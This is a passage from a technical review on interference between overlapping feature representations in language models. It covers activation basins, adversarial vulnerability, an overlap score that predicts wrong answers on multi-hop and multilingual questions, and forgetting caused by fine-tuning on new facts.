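This is good evidence that language models treat some meaningful directions as special. It is weaker evidence for superposition, since a model could do this without having more features than dimensions. The result could also come from a general tendency to return activations to the region that natural text occupies. A high *p* is not enough to identify a feature, because the directions with the highest values in preliminary searches did not otherwise behave like features. The exponent describes which disturbances a model resists, but it doesn't measure how much interference remains afterwards.

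### Correction towards the wrong state

To study where disturbed activations go, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, measured where a block of layers in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models spreads nearby activations apart and where it keeps them together. Activations from real text lay in separate basins, regions of low spreading with a barrier between them. Artificial activations with similar overall statistics usually shared one basin. When the researchers inserted the artificial activations into a model, those activations behaved more and more like natural ones over the following layers.

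Steering can move an activation from one basin to another. Llama 3 8B Instruct has one basin for refusing a request and another for complying. When Finlayson and colleagues steered the first token of a response into the refusal basin, the model refused to explain why the sky is blue.

This suggests that correction could make confabulation worse. A small disturbance would leave the activation in its basin, and later layers would remove it. A disturbance large enough to cross the barrier would move the activation into a different basin, and later layers would then remove the remaining signs of the disturbance. The model would have a clean representation of the wrong thing, which is roughly what a confident false answer requires. Applying this to facts is still speculation, because the experiments covered only refusal and the choice of language. Finlayson and colleagues expect the geometry to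 be more complicated for very similar activations, and competing answers to one question may have such activations.

Language models also make corrections that may have nothing to do with interference. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven open model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between the two contributions. They suggest that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes unsuitable ones. The removed features could include interference, but they could equally be plausible features that the context rules out. GPT-2 has plateaus but does not show this pattern, so its plateaus must have some other cause.

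### Inputs that make interference add up

All of these experiments concern typical disturbances. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, without changing the correct answer, to make a model misclassify it. That person can look for an alteration that makes many small overlaps between features push in the same direction.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied this in small classifiers where they could control how much the features overlapped. Each input contains some evidence for every class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has to pass this evidence through a limited number of dimensions. Because the same rule gives the correct answer for an altered input, they could tell whether a change in the network's answer was an error or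 was justified.

In this setting, attacks clearly succeed because class directions overlap. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular class directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack was 98.7% for two classes, 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. With five dimensions, it fell from 92.0% with one class per dimension to 33.5% with four. Ordinary mistakes also lower these accuracies, so they can be below 100% even where no attack succeeds.

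Superposition is not the only cause of vulnerability to adversarial attacks in larger networks. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers on ten classes of small photographs and varied the width of the layer just before the output. Accuracy under attack was 11.5% when that layer had two dimensions and only 13.8% when it had ten, as many as there were classes. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for this vulnerability but not necessary. Overlap in earlier layers may still have contributed to the low accuracy.

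The full-width image classifier correctly classified 89.1% of ordinary images and 77.2% of images degraded by blur, noise or weather effects, but 13.8% under attack. The theory of correction allows for a similar gap between average and worst-case performance. Hänni and colleagues guarantee a correct result for all but a negligible fraction of inputs, and an attacker searches for the exceptions. A language model could therefore correct nearly all the interference in everyday text and still fail on rare combinations of features.

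Researchers don't yet know whether factual questions often produce such combinations. Neither Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim nor Stevinson and colleagues measured false factual answers. The attacks are relevant to the proposal to compare errors across training runs, which works only if the overlap is accidental. Only 5% of attacks on one classifier also worked on another when the inputs for different classes were independent. When the data had a strong pattern of correlation, the classifiers' features were arranged almost identically and 98% of attacks carried over.

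### Training for nearly orthogonal features

A direct test of the interference hypothesis would reduce the overlap between features in a language model and count its false answers. *Superposition Without Interference?* provides part of the method. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf further trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, penalizing overlap between the feature directions. They inserted the autoencoder halfway through Gemma 2 2B, so that all information had to pass through it, and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematics problems.

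They also proved that the side effects of changing one feature have an upper limit, which falls as the average squared overlap between features falls. To check this in practice, they swapped the feature for one first name with the feature for another while the model solved word problems. Ideally, this would turn a problem about one man into the same problem about another. With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in 74.9% of the solutions, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. The model's accuracy on the problems did not change significantly.

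The researchers also measured how much of the original wording remained after the exchange and how much the set of active features changed. The strongest penalty did slightly better than no penalty on both measures, but the two weaker penalties did worse than none. This suggests that less overlap does not always mean fewer side effects.

Less overlap therefore seems to make interventions more precise, at least when the penalty is strong. That would make steering experiments on factual recall more reliable. But the answer to a word problem doesn't depend on the name in it, so the experiment could not show whether less overlap makes answers more accurate. Testing that would require asking closed-book questions of models trained with and without the penalty, after checking that both had learned the same facts.

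## Predicting wrong answers from overlapping representations

Retraining a language model to reduce the overlap between its features would take a lot of compute. Lu and colleagues tested for read-out interference with less compute by leaving their models unchanged. They measured the angles between the concepts that a question combines and checked whether the models were wrong more often when the angles were small. Their practical aim was to find the questions a model is likely to get wrong without having to ask them.

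### Why close directions are fragile

Suppose an activation vector *h* contains two features with strengths *f*₁ and *f*₂, whose directions *w*₁ and *w*₂ have length one and meet at an angle θ. Reading along *w*₁ picks up interference of *f*₂ cos θ from feature 2. A later layer can avoid this by reading along a different vector, a probe *b*₁ that is perpendicular to *w*₂ and satisfies *b*₁·*w*₁ = 1. The reading is then

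*b*₁·*h* = *f*₁(*b*₁·*w*₁) + *f*₂(*b*₁·*w*₂) = *f*₁

This is exact for any nonzero θ. When features outnumber dimensions, no probe can be perpendicular to all the other directions. But *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that if few features are active at once, suitable probes can still read a number of features that grows exponentially with the layer's width, with only a small error.

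This method is sensitive to noise, meaning anything else in the activation vector, including interference from other features. The shortest probe that works has length 1/sin θ and can multiply noise by that factor, which is 1 at 90 degrees, 1.15 at 60 degrees, 2.9 at 20 degrees and 11.5 at 5 degrees. So with a good probe, moderate overlap does little harm, but nearly parallel directions do a lot.

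Mathematicians have similar results for many features. *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees for Estimating a Sparse Vector Under Random Noise* (Ben-Haim, Eldar and Elad, 2009) derives recovery guarantees that depend on the largest cosine between any two directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves that the ReLU read-out of the 2022 toy model usually identifies the active features when the directions overlap little and few features are on. These theorems give conditions under which recovery succeeds. They don't imply that it fails when overlap is high, so Lu and colleagues have to assume that language models decode imperfectly.

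They also consider a layer whose probes are slightly off. If each probe is off by a vector of length η, the extra error in a reading is at most η times the length of *h*. Two features of strength 1 give *h* a length of 1.41 if they are perpendicular and almost 2 if they are nearly parallel. Compared with perpendicular features, nearly parallel ones therefore raise the limit on the extra error by about 40% at most, and features that point in opposite directions lower it.

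### The compositional-interference score

The compositional-interference score, or CI, summarises the overlap among the *n* directions that represent a question's concepts:

CI = maxᵢ (1/*n*) Σⱼ |cos θᵢⱼ|

The calculation averages each direction's absolute cosines with all directions in the set, including itself, then takes the largest of these averages. The table shows this calculation for the command "jump left twice", using invented cosines.

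| | jump | left | twice | Average of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jump | 1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.43 |
| left | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| twice | −0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |

The score is 0.60, and it comes from "twice", the concept that overlaps most with the others. If "left" and "twice" were perpendicular, the score would fall to 0.43, and if all three were perpendicular, it would be 0.33. With only two directions, the score is (1 + |cos θ|)/2.

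The score uses absolute values, so negative overlap counts as much as positive overlap, even though the toy network's ReLU removes much of the negative overlap. The score also counts all overlap as harmful, but *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes constructive interference.

Lu and colleagues don't know the models' true features, so they use activation vectors in their place. In language models, these vectors cluster by the type of prompt and task, which can hide differences between individual concepts. They therefore subtract the average vector of each cluster before measuring angles. They use a 10% validation set to choose which layer to measure, usually one near the middle of the network.

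### Small transformers trained on commands

SCAN is an artificial benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "jump left twice" into sequences of actions. Lu and colleagues trained 10-layer transformers with widths of 8, 12, 32 and 64. They varied the share of distinct commands in the training data from 4% to 80% but kept the number of training examples at 100,000. They represented each concept by its average activation across commands and tested the models on new combinations.

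With 4% coverage, accuracy was 17% at width 8, 70% at width 12 and 79% at both 32 and 64. Models of different widths differ in more than overlap, so the main analysis compares commands within a single model. In the 13 settings with enough successes and failures to analyse, commands with higher scores failed more often, and the correlation between score and correctness ranged from −0.045 to −0.283.

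To test how well the score identifies individual errors, they ranked the commands by score, from highest to lowest, and computed the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). This is roughly the average share of errors among the top-ranked commands as one moves down the list. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random ranking gives about the model's overall failure rate. At width 12 and 4% coverage, the PR-AUC was 0.459 against a failure rate of 0.297. At width 8 and 8% coverage, it was 0.572 against 0.532, so the score was barely useful there.

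The relationship mostly remained among commands with the same number of concepts, so high scores probably don't just identify long commands. They might also reflect how often the concepts appeared in training, separately or together, which Lu and colleagues could count exactly in SCAN. CI correlated more strongly with correctness than either count did in 11 of the 13 settings.

Their most interesting control used 75 models trained on the same data with different random seeds. They ranked each model's commands with its own scores and with the scores from each of the other 74. A model's own scores predicted its errors better in about 55% of these comparisons, where chance would give 50% (*p* = 0.008). So part of the signal is specific to a training run, as accidental overlap would be. But another model's scores worked almost as well, which suggests that most of the signal comes from the shared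 data. The models made errors only about 1.5% of the time on average, and the noise from having so few errors would also pull the 55% towards 50%.

SCAN commands use only 13 different words, so a model with 64 dimensions can give each word its own direction. The models still placed words with similar roles close together at low coverage, and spread them out at higher coverage. The experiment therefore links errors to overlap, but not necessarily to a shortage of dimensions.

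CI worked less well on commands with only two concepts. Some models responded to "jump twice" with three jumps, which Lu and colleagues attribute to confusion between operators, not to interference among active concepts. But reading "twice" as "thrice" looks much like the phantom features of the toy model. CI can't detect this because it includes only the concepts in the command, and "thrice" isn't one of them. Confabulated answers also contain concepts that aren't in the prompt. For the question about Karpathy's papers, CI would measure the overlap between Karpathy and the request for a paper, but not between Karpathy and Krizhevsky, whose paper the model named.

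### Two-hop questions

Answering a two-hop question requires using one fact to find another. To give the birth year of the author of *1984*, a model has to identify George Orwell and then recall when he was born. Lu and colleagues took most of their questions and their prompts, each with ten worked examples, from *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025). Some of their 26 datasets involve arithmetic or translation. For each two-hop question, they measured the angle between the model's activations on the two single-hop questions, without showing the model the combined question.

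The researchers kept only combined questions for which the model answered both single-hop questions correctly. The main strength of this design is that missing knowledge of either fact can't explain a wrong answer. For example, a model asked when the author of *1984* was born can already answer who wrote the book and when Orwell was born. The models still failed on most of the combined questions.

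| Model | Correlation with accuracy, questions grouped by score | Correlation with correctness, single questions | PR-AUC | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.855 | −0.210 | 0.873 | 0.784 |
| OLMo-7B | −0.902 | −0.146 | 0.836 | 0.786 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.914 | −0.207 | 0.699 | 0.603 |

The correlations in the first column are much stronger than those in the second because grouping averages away most of the variation between questions. Suppose ten equal groups have accuracies that rise in even steps from 10% in the highest-scoring group to 35% in the lowest. The grouped correlation is then a perfect −1, but the correlation for single questions is only about −0.19, and the model still gets 65% of the questions in the lowest-scoring group wrong. The relationship on Llama is real but weak, since a correlation of −0.210 means that the score accounts for about 4% of the variation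 in whether an answer is correct.

The result also depends on the adjustment for clusters. Without it, the single-question correlation for Llama changes sign, to +0.178, and the PR-AUC falls to 0.778, just below the failure rate. According to Lu and colleagues, this happens because combinations of tasks differ in their range of angles and in difficulty. Within each combination, higher scores still went with more errors. That makes the adjustment reasonable, but the model's later layers receive the unadjusted vectors. The adjusted angles measure interference only if those layers largely ignore what the vectors in a cluster have in common.

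Two-hop failures also have explanations that don't involve overlap. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-layer transformer on invented facts. The model learned every fact individually, but it could use a fact as the second hop of a new question only if that fact had appeared as a second hop in training. Otherwise, its accuracy stayed near chance. They argue that training on single facts teaches the upper layers to output a finished answer, but not to use an intermediate answer to look up a second fact. When they trained the upper layers to do this lookup for the facts the model had only seen alone, accuracy improved substantially.

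Associations can produce similar errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes questions about scientists that models got wrong even though they answered both supporting questions correctly. The paper attributes these errors to a common association from pretraining that overrode the decisive detail in the question. Giving the model the scientist's profile removed nearly all the errors.

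*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied questions with two to four hops. Llama 3 8B failed on 1,294 of the 2,508 questions whose component facts it had learned. In these failures, the final answer was harder to detect in the early layers, and attention in later layers often did not make it dominant. Interference could cause this weak recall, but so could too little training on combining the facts.

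Models also don't always take the intermediate step. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that Llama 3 3B could give the birth year of a film's director without any detectable representation of the director. On such questions, the model may never combine the two representations whose angle Lu and colleagues measured. Khandelwal and Pavlick also measured how often models fail a combined question after answering its parts correctly. This rate fell from 72% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 39% in the 405-billion-parameter model. It did not improve between the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models, although the larger one is twice as wide. If random overlap caused most of these failures, the extra width should have helped, unless the larger model also had more features active at once.

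### Facts in other languages

The third experiment used facts from KLAR, a dataset that Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) built for *Lost in Multilinguality*. Lu and colleagues tested ten languages and treated each question as a combination of a fact and a language. They took the fact's vector from the English version of the question. They represented the language with a set of perpendicular directions that covered 99% of the variation in 8,000 samples of ordinary text.

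With this set-up, CI is, apart from a constant, the fact's average absolute cosine with all the language's directions, rather than a measure of a single angle. If a fact's vector lies entirely along one of 100 language directions, its cosines add up to 1, but if it is spread evenly over all 100, each cosine is 0.1 and they add up to 10. Two facts can therefore lie equally within a language's space and have very different scores.

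On Llama-3.2-3B, higher scores went with more errors in all ten languages. The single-question correlations ranged from −0.081 for Chinese to −0.288 for Dutch. The PR-AUC was 0.419 for Dutch, where the failure rate was 0.219, and 0.769 for Korean, where the failure rate was 0.710. Lu and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, and the PR-AUC exceeded the failure rate in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and language, significantly in 18 of them.

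The exception was Chinese on Qwen, with a PR-AUC of 0.226 against a failure rate of 0.237. Qwen's training included a lot of Chinese text, so Lu and colleagues suggest that it may recall some facts directly in Chinese without going through English. In that case, the angle between the English fact and the Chinese language wouldn't matter. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

The results were less consistent for whole topics, such as national capitals. On held-out facts, the correlation between a topic's score and its accuracy was significant in only five of the ten languages. It was −0.26 for Japanese, which was not significant, and slightly positive for Vietnamese. Lu and colleagues nevertheless describe a strong relationship in most languages and use Japanese as their example.

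Restricting the test to facts that the model knows in English also rules out less than it does for two-hop questions, because the model may know the fact but not the word it needs in the other language. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, found that Llama-3.2-3B could translate the expected answers from English only 56% of the time. When the correct English answer had appeared in the middle layers, the model converted it into the right final answer 40% of the time, and adding a general "translate" vector raised this to 68%. The researchers used the same vector for every fact and language, so many of these failures probably came from too weak a signal to translate, regardless of the angle of the particular fact.

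How often a fact appears in training is another possible cause. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer of 1,197 KLAR facts. In a version of OLMo-7B, the logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability of correct recall. A simple cut-off on the count correctly predicted success or failure for 60% to 84% of individual facts, depending on the language. The angles may also differ between frequent and rare facts, so CI could partly be measuring frequency.

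Lu and colleagues compared CI with frequency only in SCAN, because the training data of most language models is private and hard to search. But OLMo's data is public, so they could have made the comparison for at least one of their models.

*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) found wrong reference answers and translation errors in KLAR, so some of the counted failures may have been correct answers. Random mistakes of this kind would weaken the correlations, but mistakes concentrated in certain topics could distort them in either direction.

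### From prediction to cause

CI predicts errors better than chance across three kinds of task and several model families, which is what read-out interference would produce. Because the two-hop test was restricted to known components, its result is hard to explain by missing facts. But Lu and colleagues measured the angles without changing them. Concepts that a model has rarely combined may have small angles between them and also be hard to combine, without the small angles causing the difficulty. Shi and colleagues treat successfully reading a feature as weak evidence about its role, and require intervening on the feature and measuring a change in behaviour to support a causal claim.

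Using whole activation vectors makes the cause harder to identify. The vector at the end of a question about Orwell's birth year contains features for Orwell, dates, the prompt format and probably the answer itself. Two such vectors can point in similar directions because they share some features or because different features overlap, and only the overlap is interference. Subtracting the cluster averages removes features common to a whole group of questions, but not those that two particular questions share.

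The experiments also provide little evidence about why a model confabulates instead of admitting doubt. Lu and colleagues counted every answer that didn't match the expected one as an error, and didn't separate confident errors from hesitant ones. In the two-hop prompts, all ten worked examples gave an answer, so the models had little reason to reply "I don't know". The results therefore show, at most, that overlap helps to produce wrong candidate answers. Even that evidence is correlational, whereas Kaplan and colleagues changed the overlap between facts directly in their fine-tuning experiments.

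## Fine-tuning on new facts and the loss of old ones

When developers fine-tune a language model on questions and answers, some answers usually contain facts the model did not learn in pretraining. Several researchers had suspected that this teaches models to confabulate. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2-S and short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?"

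The researchers first tested what the model already knew by asking each question ten times, each time after a different set of four worked examples. A fact counted as highly known if the model's most probable answer was right all ten times. It counted as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, either as its most probable answer or in 16 random answers drawn for each set of examples. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on 6,142 questions each, varying only the share of unknown facts.

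The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and its accuracy fell late in training, as it finally learned the unknown ones. A copy trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly at its best point, early in training, but only 55.8% after 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The test questions shared no people, places or answers with the training questions, so the training never contradicted the facts the model lost.

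Gekhman and colleagues attributed the damage to the model learning a habit of giving answers that its own knowledge doesn't support. Their main evidence is that accuracy fell even on kinds of question that were not in the training data. It fell by up to 6 points on seven such kinds, compared with up to 14 points on the kinds that were in the training data. For example, training on where unfamiliar places are located could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

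They also replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". Long training then no longer reduced accuracy, which stayed at 61.8% on the questions the model chose to answer. This fits the habit explanation, but the change also removed the new facts from the training data, so they could not interfere with the old ones.

### Separating new facts from the rest of training

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment, mainly on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model. They sorted facts by the same method but kept only the highly known and unknown ones. They trained the model on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on held-out highly known facts.

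Accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off once the model had learned them. When the model trained only on the known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. So the loss came from training on the unknown facts, and neither the question format nor long training alone would have caused it.

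The same thing happened in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which ended 11 to 12 points below their known-only controls. Accuracy fell more on facts that the models had known less firmly. It dropped by 18 to 21 points on questions that they had originally answered correctly with only some sets of worked examples.

### City-like names and random identifiers

To find out how new facts damage old ones, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and randomly assigned each a real country. Some places had city-like names made by recombining tokens from real place names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question, the countries and the training procedure were the same for both. The number of new facts ranged from 1,000 to 1,000,000, and the model learned all of them in every condition.

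City-like names caused more forgetting as their number grew, up to 39 points at a million facts. Random identifiers caused 0 to 4 points of forgetting at every size. Changing the answers made little difference. With a million facts, city-like names caused 38 to 41 points of forgetting and identifiers about 4, whether the answers were real countries, invented country names or random labels.

A graded version of the test used 10,000 facts and two intermediate kinds of name, made by replacing one or two tokens of a city-like name with tokens from the identifiers. The table shows the average cosine similarity between each kind of name and real cities in the model's last layer before fine-tuning.

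| Names of the invented places | Average cosine with real cities | Accuracy lost on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

These results are hard to explain by a shortage of capacity. Storing a million identifiers takes at least as much capacity as storing a million city-like names, since the model has to match each one with one of the same countries. If new facts displaced old ones because the model was full, both sets should have displaced them.

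A general answering habit doesn't explain the difference either, because the model was trained equally often in both sets to answer questions about places it had never encountered. A narrower habit of guessing whenever a name looked like a city's could still explain it. The experiment also used only one kind of question, so it can't explain why Gekhman and colleagues found damage to kinds of question absent from training. A habit may well have caused some of that damage.

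### Drift, self-distillation and frozen layers

Kaplan and colleagues also looked for the damage inside the model by measuring how far its vectors for held-out place names turned during fine-tuning. They took each vector at the name's last token, halfway through the network, and calculated its drift as one minus the cosine between its old and new directions. Drift reached about 5% in the first epoch for every type of new name, then stayed there for random identifiers but rose to about 11% for city-like names. The vectors for held-out places also moved relative to one another and, on average, away from those for the invented places.

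They could prevent most of the drift and the forgetting with self-distillation, which trains a model to stay close to an earlier version of itself:

1. Train the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learns the question format.
2. Save a frozen copy, called the teacher.
3. Continue training on known and unknown facts together, with an added penalty for departing from the teacher's word probabilities.

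In the main experiment, this left accuracy on held-out facts at 91%, compared with 78% after ordinary fine-tuning, and the model still learned 93% of the new facts. Methods that restrict changes to the weights helped much less. The best of them, LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, reached 83%.

In the experiment with 10,000 city-like names, the penalty worked about as well when it covered only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position as when it covered the whole vocabulary. With 76 random tokens, it had no effect. The penalty seems to work mainly by preserving the relative probabilities of plausible answers, such as Italy and Greece.

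Kaplan and colleagues take this as further evidence for interference, because self-distillation kept the drift at 5%, the same as with random identifiers. But self-distillation penalizes changes in the output, so it would also limit an answering habit or any other change that altered the model's answers. It is a good remedy, but its success is weaker evidence about the cause than the comparison of names is.

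Freezing part of the model also protected old facts. When only the attention layers were trained, the small model kept 93% of the held-out facts but learned only 1% of the new ones. When only the MLPs were trained, it learned 94% of the new facts but forgot as much as in ordinary fine-tuning. This agrees with other evidence that much factual lookup happens in the MLPs. In the two larger models, however, restricting training to the attention weights did not prevent forgetting. Training had to be restricted further, to a single type of attention matrix.

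Both remedies also worked on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset that includes facts only incidentally. Held-out accuracy ended 7.4 points below its peak after ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 points below with self-distillation and 0.9 points below with attention-only training. The test had only 229 questions, so the two remedies differed by about two answers.

### How learning about Bergadena could change Milan

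Kaplan and colleagues explain the forgetting with an associative memory, a single matrix *W* that links subjects to answers. Each subject *x* has a key *k*ₓ, the vector that represents it inside the model. Each answer *y* has an output vector *u*ᵧ. Storing the fact that Milan is in Italy adds the product of Italy's output vector and Milan's key, so the whole memory is a sum over all stored subjects:

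*W* = Σ *u*(answer to *x*) *k*ₓᵀ

To answer a question about Milan, the model multiplies *W* by Milan's key and compares the result with each country's output vector. The score for country *y* is

*s*ᵧ(Milan) = *u*ᵧᵀ *W* *k*(Milan)

and the country with the highest score wins.

Now the model trains on "Bergadena is in Greece". Before this step it assigns each country some probability *p*ᵧ of being the answer. Under the usual training loss, the step strengthens Greece and weakens every country in proportion to its current probability:

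Δ*W* = η (*u*(Greece) − *ū*) *k*(Bergadena)ᵀ

Here η is the learning rate and *ū* is the average of the output vectors, weighted by the probabilities *p*ᵧ. Multiplying this change by Milan's key shows what happens to Milan's scores:

Δ*s*ᵧ(Milan) = η × [*u*ᵧ · (*u*(Greece) − *ū*)] × [*k*(Bergadena) · *k*(Milan)]

The first bracket depends only on the answers and on what the model guessed for Bergadena. Milan appears only in the second bracket, which is the overlap between the two keys. If the keys were perpendicular, learning about Bergadena would not change the model's output for Milan.

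Suppose all the vectors have length one, the output vectors are perpendicular to one another and the learning rate is 0.1. Before the step, the model's probabilities for Bergadena are 1% for Greece and 40% for Italy, because the name sounds Italian. With an overlap of 0.71, Greece's score for Milan rises by 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.71 = 0.070, and Italy's falls by 0.1 × 0.40 × 0.71 = 0.028. Italy's lead over Greece therefore shrinks by about 0.1. With an overlap of 0.45, it would shrink by 0.06.

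Other invented places push Milan towards other countries, so many of these changes cancel. What remains after *M* new facts is a random fluctuation that tends to grow with

*S* = ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_M²

where each ρ is the overlap between one new key and Milan's. The model forgets Milan's country when the fluctuation exceeds Italy's original lead, *m*. If the fluctuation roughly follows a bell curve, then

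probability of forgetting ≈ *g*( *m* / (η √(*S*/*d*)) )

where *d* is the number of dimensions and *g* is a decreasing function. Forgetting should increase with the number of new facts, their overlap with the old one and the learning rate. It should decrease with the number of dimensions and with the model's original confidence. The greater losses among less firmly known facts fit the last of these predictions.

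### Does the formula fit the data?

The formula correctly predicts the order of the results when only one factor changes. With 10,000 facts, forgetting rises with overlap, and for city-like names it rises with the number of facts.

It fails when both factors change and *S* is computed from the reported cosines. Random identifiers have an average cosine of 0.45 with real cities, so their average squared cosine is at least 0.20, and a million of them give an *S* of at least 200,000. Ten thousand city-like names give an *S* of about 5,000, or 10,000 at most if every cosine were 1. *S* is therefore at least 20 times as large for the identifiers, yet they cause a loss of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the city-like names.

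Kaplan and colleagues claim only that the formula predicts orderings, not the amount of forgetting. But the comparison above is also between orderings, so this limit on their claim doesn't explain the mismatch. They also list several simplifications, including the assumptions that keys stay fixed during training and that every new fact has a different answer. The drift measurements show that the keys move, and the invented places share a limited set of countries.

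The most likely problem with the formula is that it uses the raw cosine. Activation vectors in language models often have a large component in common, which would give even a random identifier a substantial cosine with Milan. This common component should do little harm here, because the experimenters spread the new facts evenly across countries. One fact pushes Milan towards Greece and another pushes it towards Peru, and the pushes that come through the common component have equal weight, so they largely cancel. Only the effects of overlap specific to similar names would then accumulate. Lu and colleagues had to subtract a common component before their angles predicted errors. The same correction might repair this formula, but testing that would require measuring the corrected overlaps.

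### What kind of interference is this?

The comparison of names is the best evidence so far for storage interference, because the experimenters chose the overlap instead of just observing it. However, the names also differ in other ways. Every identifier begins with "Loc_", and the model could use this prefix to keep the new facts separate from its knowledge of real places.

The city-like names also reuse pieces of real city names, which can be clues to the country. A city whose name ends in "-burg" is more likely to be in Germany than in Peru. Giving such names random countries trains the model to ignore these clues, which may cause some of the forgetting by damaging its recall of real places for which it relied on them. Replacing tokens with random ones would weaken both this effect and the overlap, so the graded test can't separate them. A better test would use names that lie close to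 real cities in the model's activations but share no tokens with them.

Even if overlap is the whole explanation, the overlap is between similar names, which can happen without superposition. Superposition is supposed to make unrelated features overlap too, but the experiment did not test whether learning about cities damages knowledge of an unrelated subject such as chemistry.

It is also uncertain how much of this applies to ordinary confabulation. The experiments with invented names used a model of 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models. The researchers also counted wrong answers regardless of the model's confidence, so the results concern how wrong answers arise, not why a model fails to withhold them. Finally, the old facts never reappear during fine-tuning, whereas text about Milan keeps appearing in pretraining and can repair the damage. A fact that appears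 only a few times in pretraining would be repaired much less.

### Forgetting that affects all facts together

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, studied the common component directly. In their model of memory, every key combines a direction μ that all facts share with a random direction *e*ᵢ that belongs to one fact:

*k*ᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) *e*ᵢ

In a high-dimensional space, any two of these keys have an overlap of about α, so learning a new fact moves every stored fact slightly in the same direction. If the new answers are spread across the vocabulary, these movements mostly cancel, as they probably did for the random identifiers. If they all come from one part of the vocabulary, the movements add up, and old facts with answers elsewhere become inaccessible.

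They demonstrated this in a small transformer trained on invented biographies. The facts about one group of people, A (home towns, employers and so on), came from one half of the possible answers, and the facts about another group, B, came from the other half. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of A's facts collapsed before the model had learned the new ones. Recall then partly recovered, although A never reappeared in training, and afterwards declined slowly.

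Palit and colleagues trace the recovery to normalisation, a step in every transformer layer that rescales vectors to a standard length. A large common shift takes up most of that length, leaving little for the part that distinguishes one fact from another. This doesn't harm the new facts at first, because the model hasn't yet learned them individually. Once it has, the shift obscures the differences between them too, and further training reverses it. When the researchers subtracted the common change from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. That decline comes from changes specific to each fact, and it most resembles the interference between Bergadena and Milan.

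The same collapse occurred in OLMo 2 1B, an open language model. Recall of old facts recovered when the new facts gave invented people random employers, cities and languages. It never recovered when the new facts matched real products with their manufacturers, probably because a product's type hints at its maker, so the common shift stayed useful. In both cases, removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction had no effect.

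A loss that persists to the end of training may therefore still be mostly a loss of access that affects all facts alike. The 15-point drop that Kaplan and colleagues measured with real facts could be mostly this kind of loss. It is less likely to explain their comparison of names, since a shift that affected all facts alike should not depend so strongly on whether the new names resemble cities.

### Other evidence on fine-tuning damage

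A model can also lose old facts after learning very few new ones. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, including that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled. When they taught each fact by repeating one statement, the model ended up answering 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly. When they used 24 varied examples for each fact, it answered 46% correctly.

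How well the model retained a fact depended on how it was taught later facts. Switching ten later facts from repetition to varied examples raised accuracy on an earlier one by 37.6 points, while changing the way the model learned the earlier fact itself made no clear difference. For facts the model could no longer use at all, 69% of its wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later. Twenty facts are far too few to fill a model of this size, so a capacity shortage can't be responsible. However, repetition also changed the weights more than varied examples did, which may explain part of the difference.

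O'Neill and colleagues tried to reduce interference by making successive weight updates closer to perpendicular. Their measure of overlap fell from 0.0076 to 0.0029, but accuracy on the harder questions about earlier facts was 46.7% with this method and 44.4% without it, a difference too small to show that the method helped. This is only weak evidence against interference, because the updates barely overlapped to begin with, and two perpendicular updates can still affect the same fact if its key overlaps with both.

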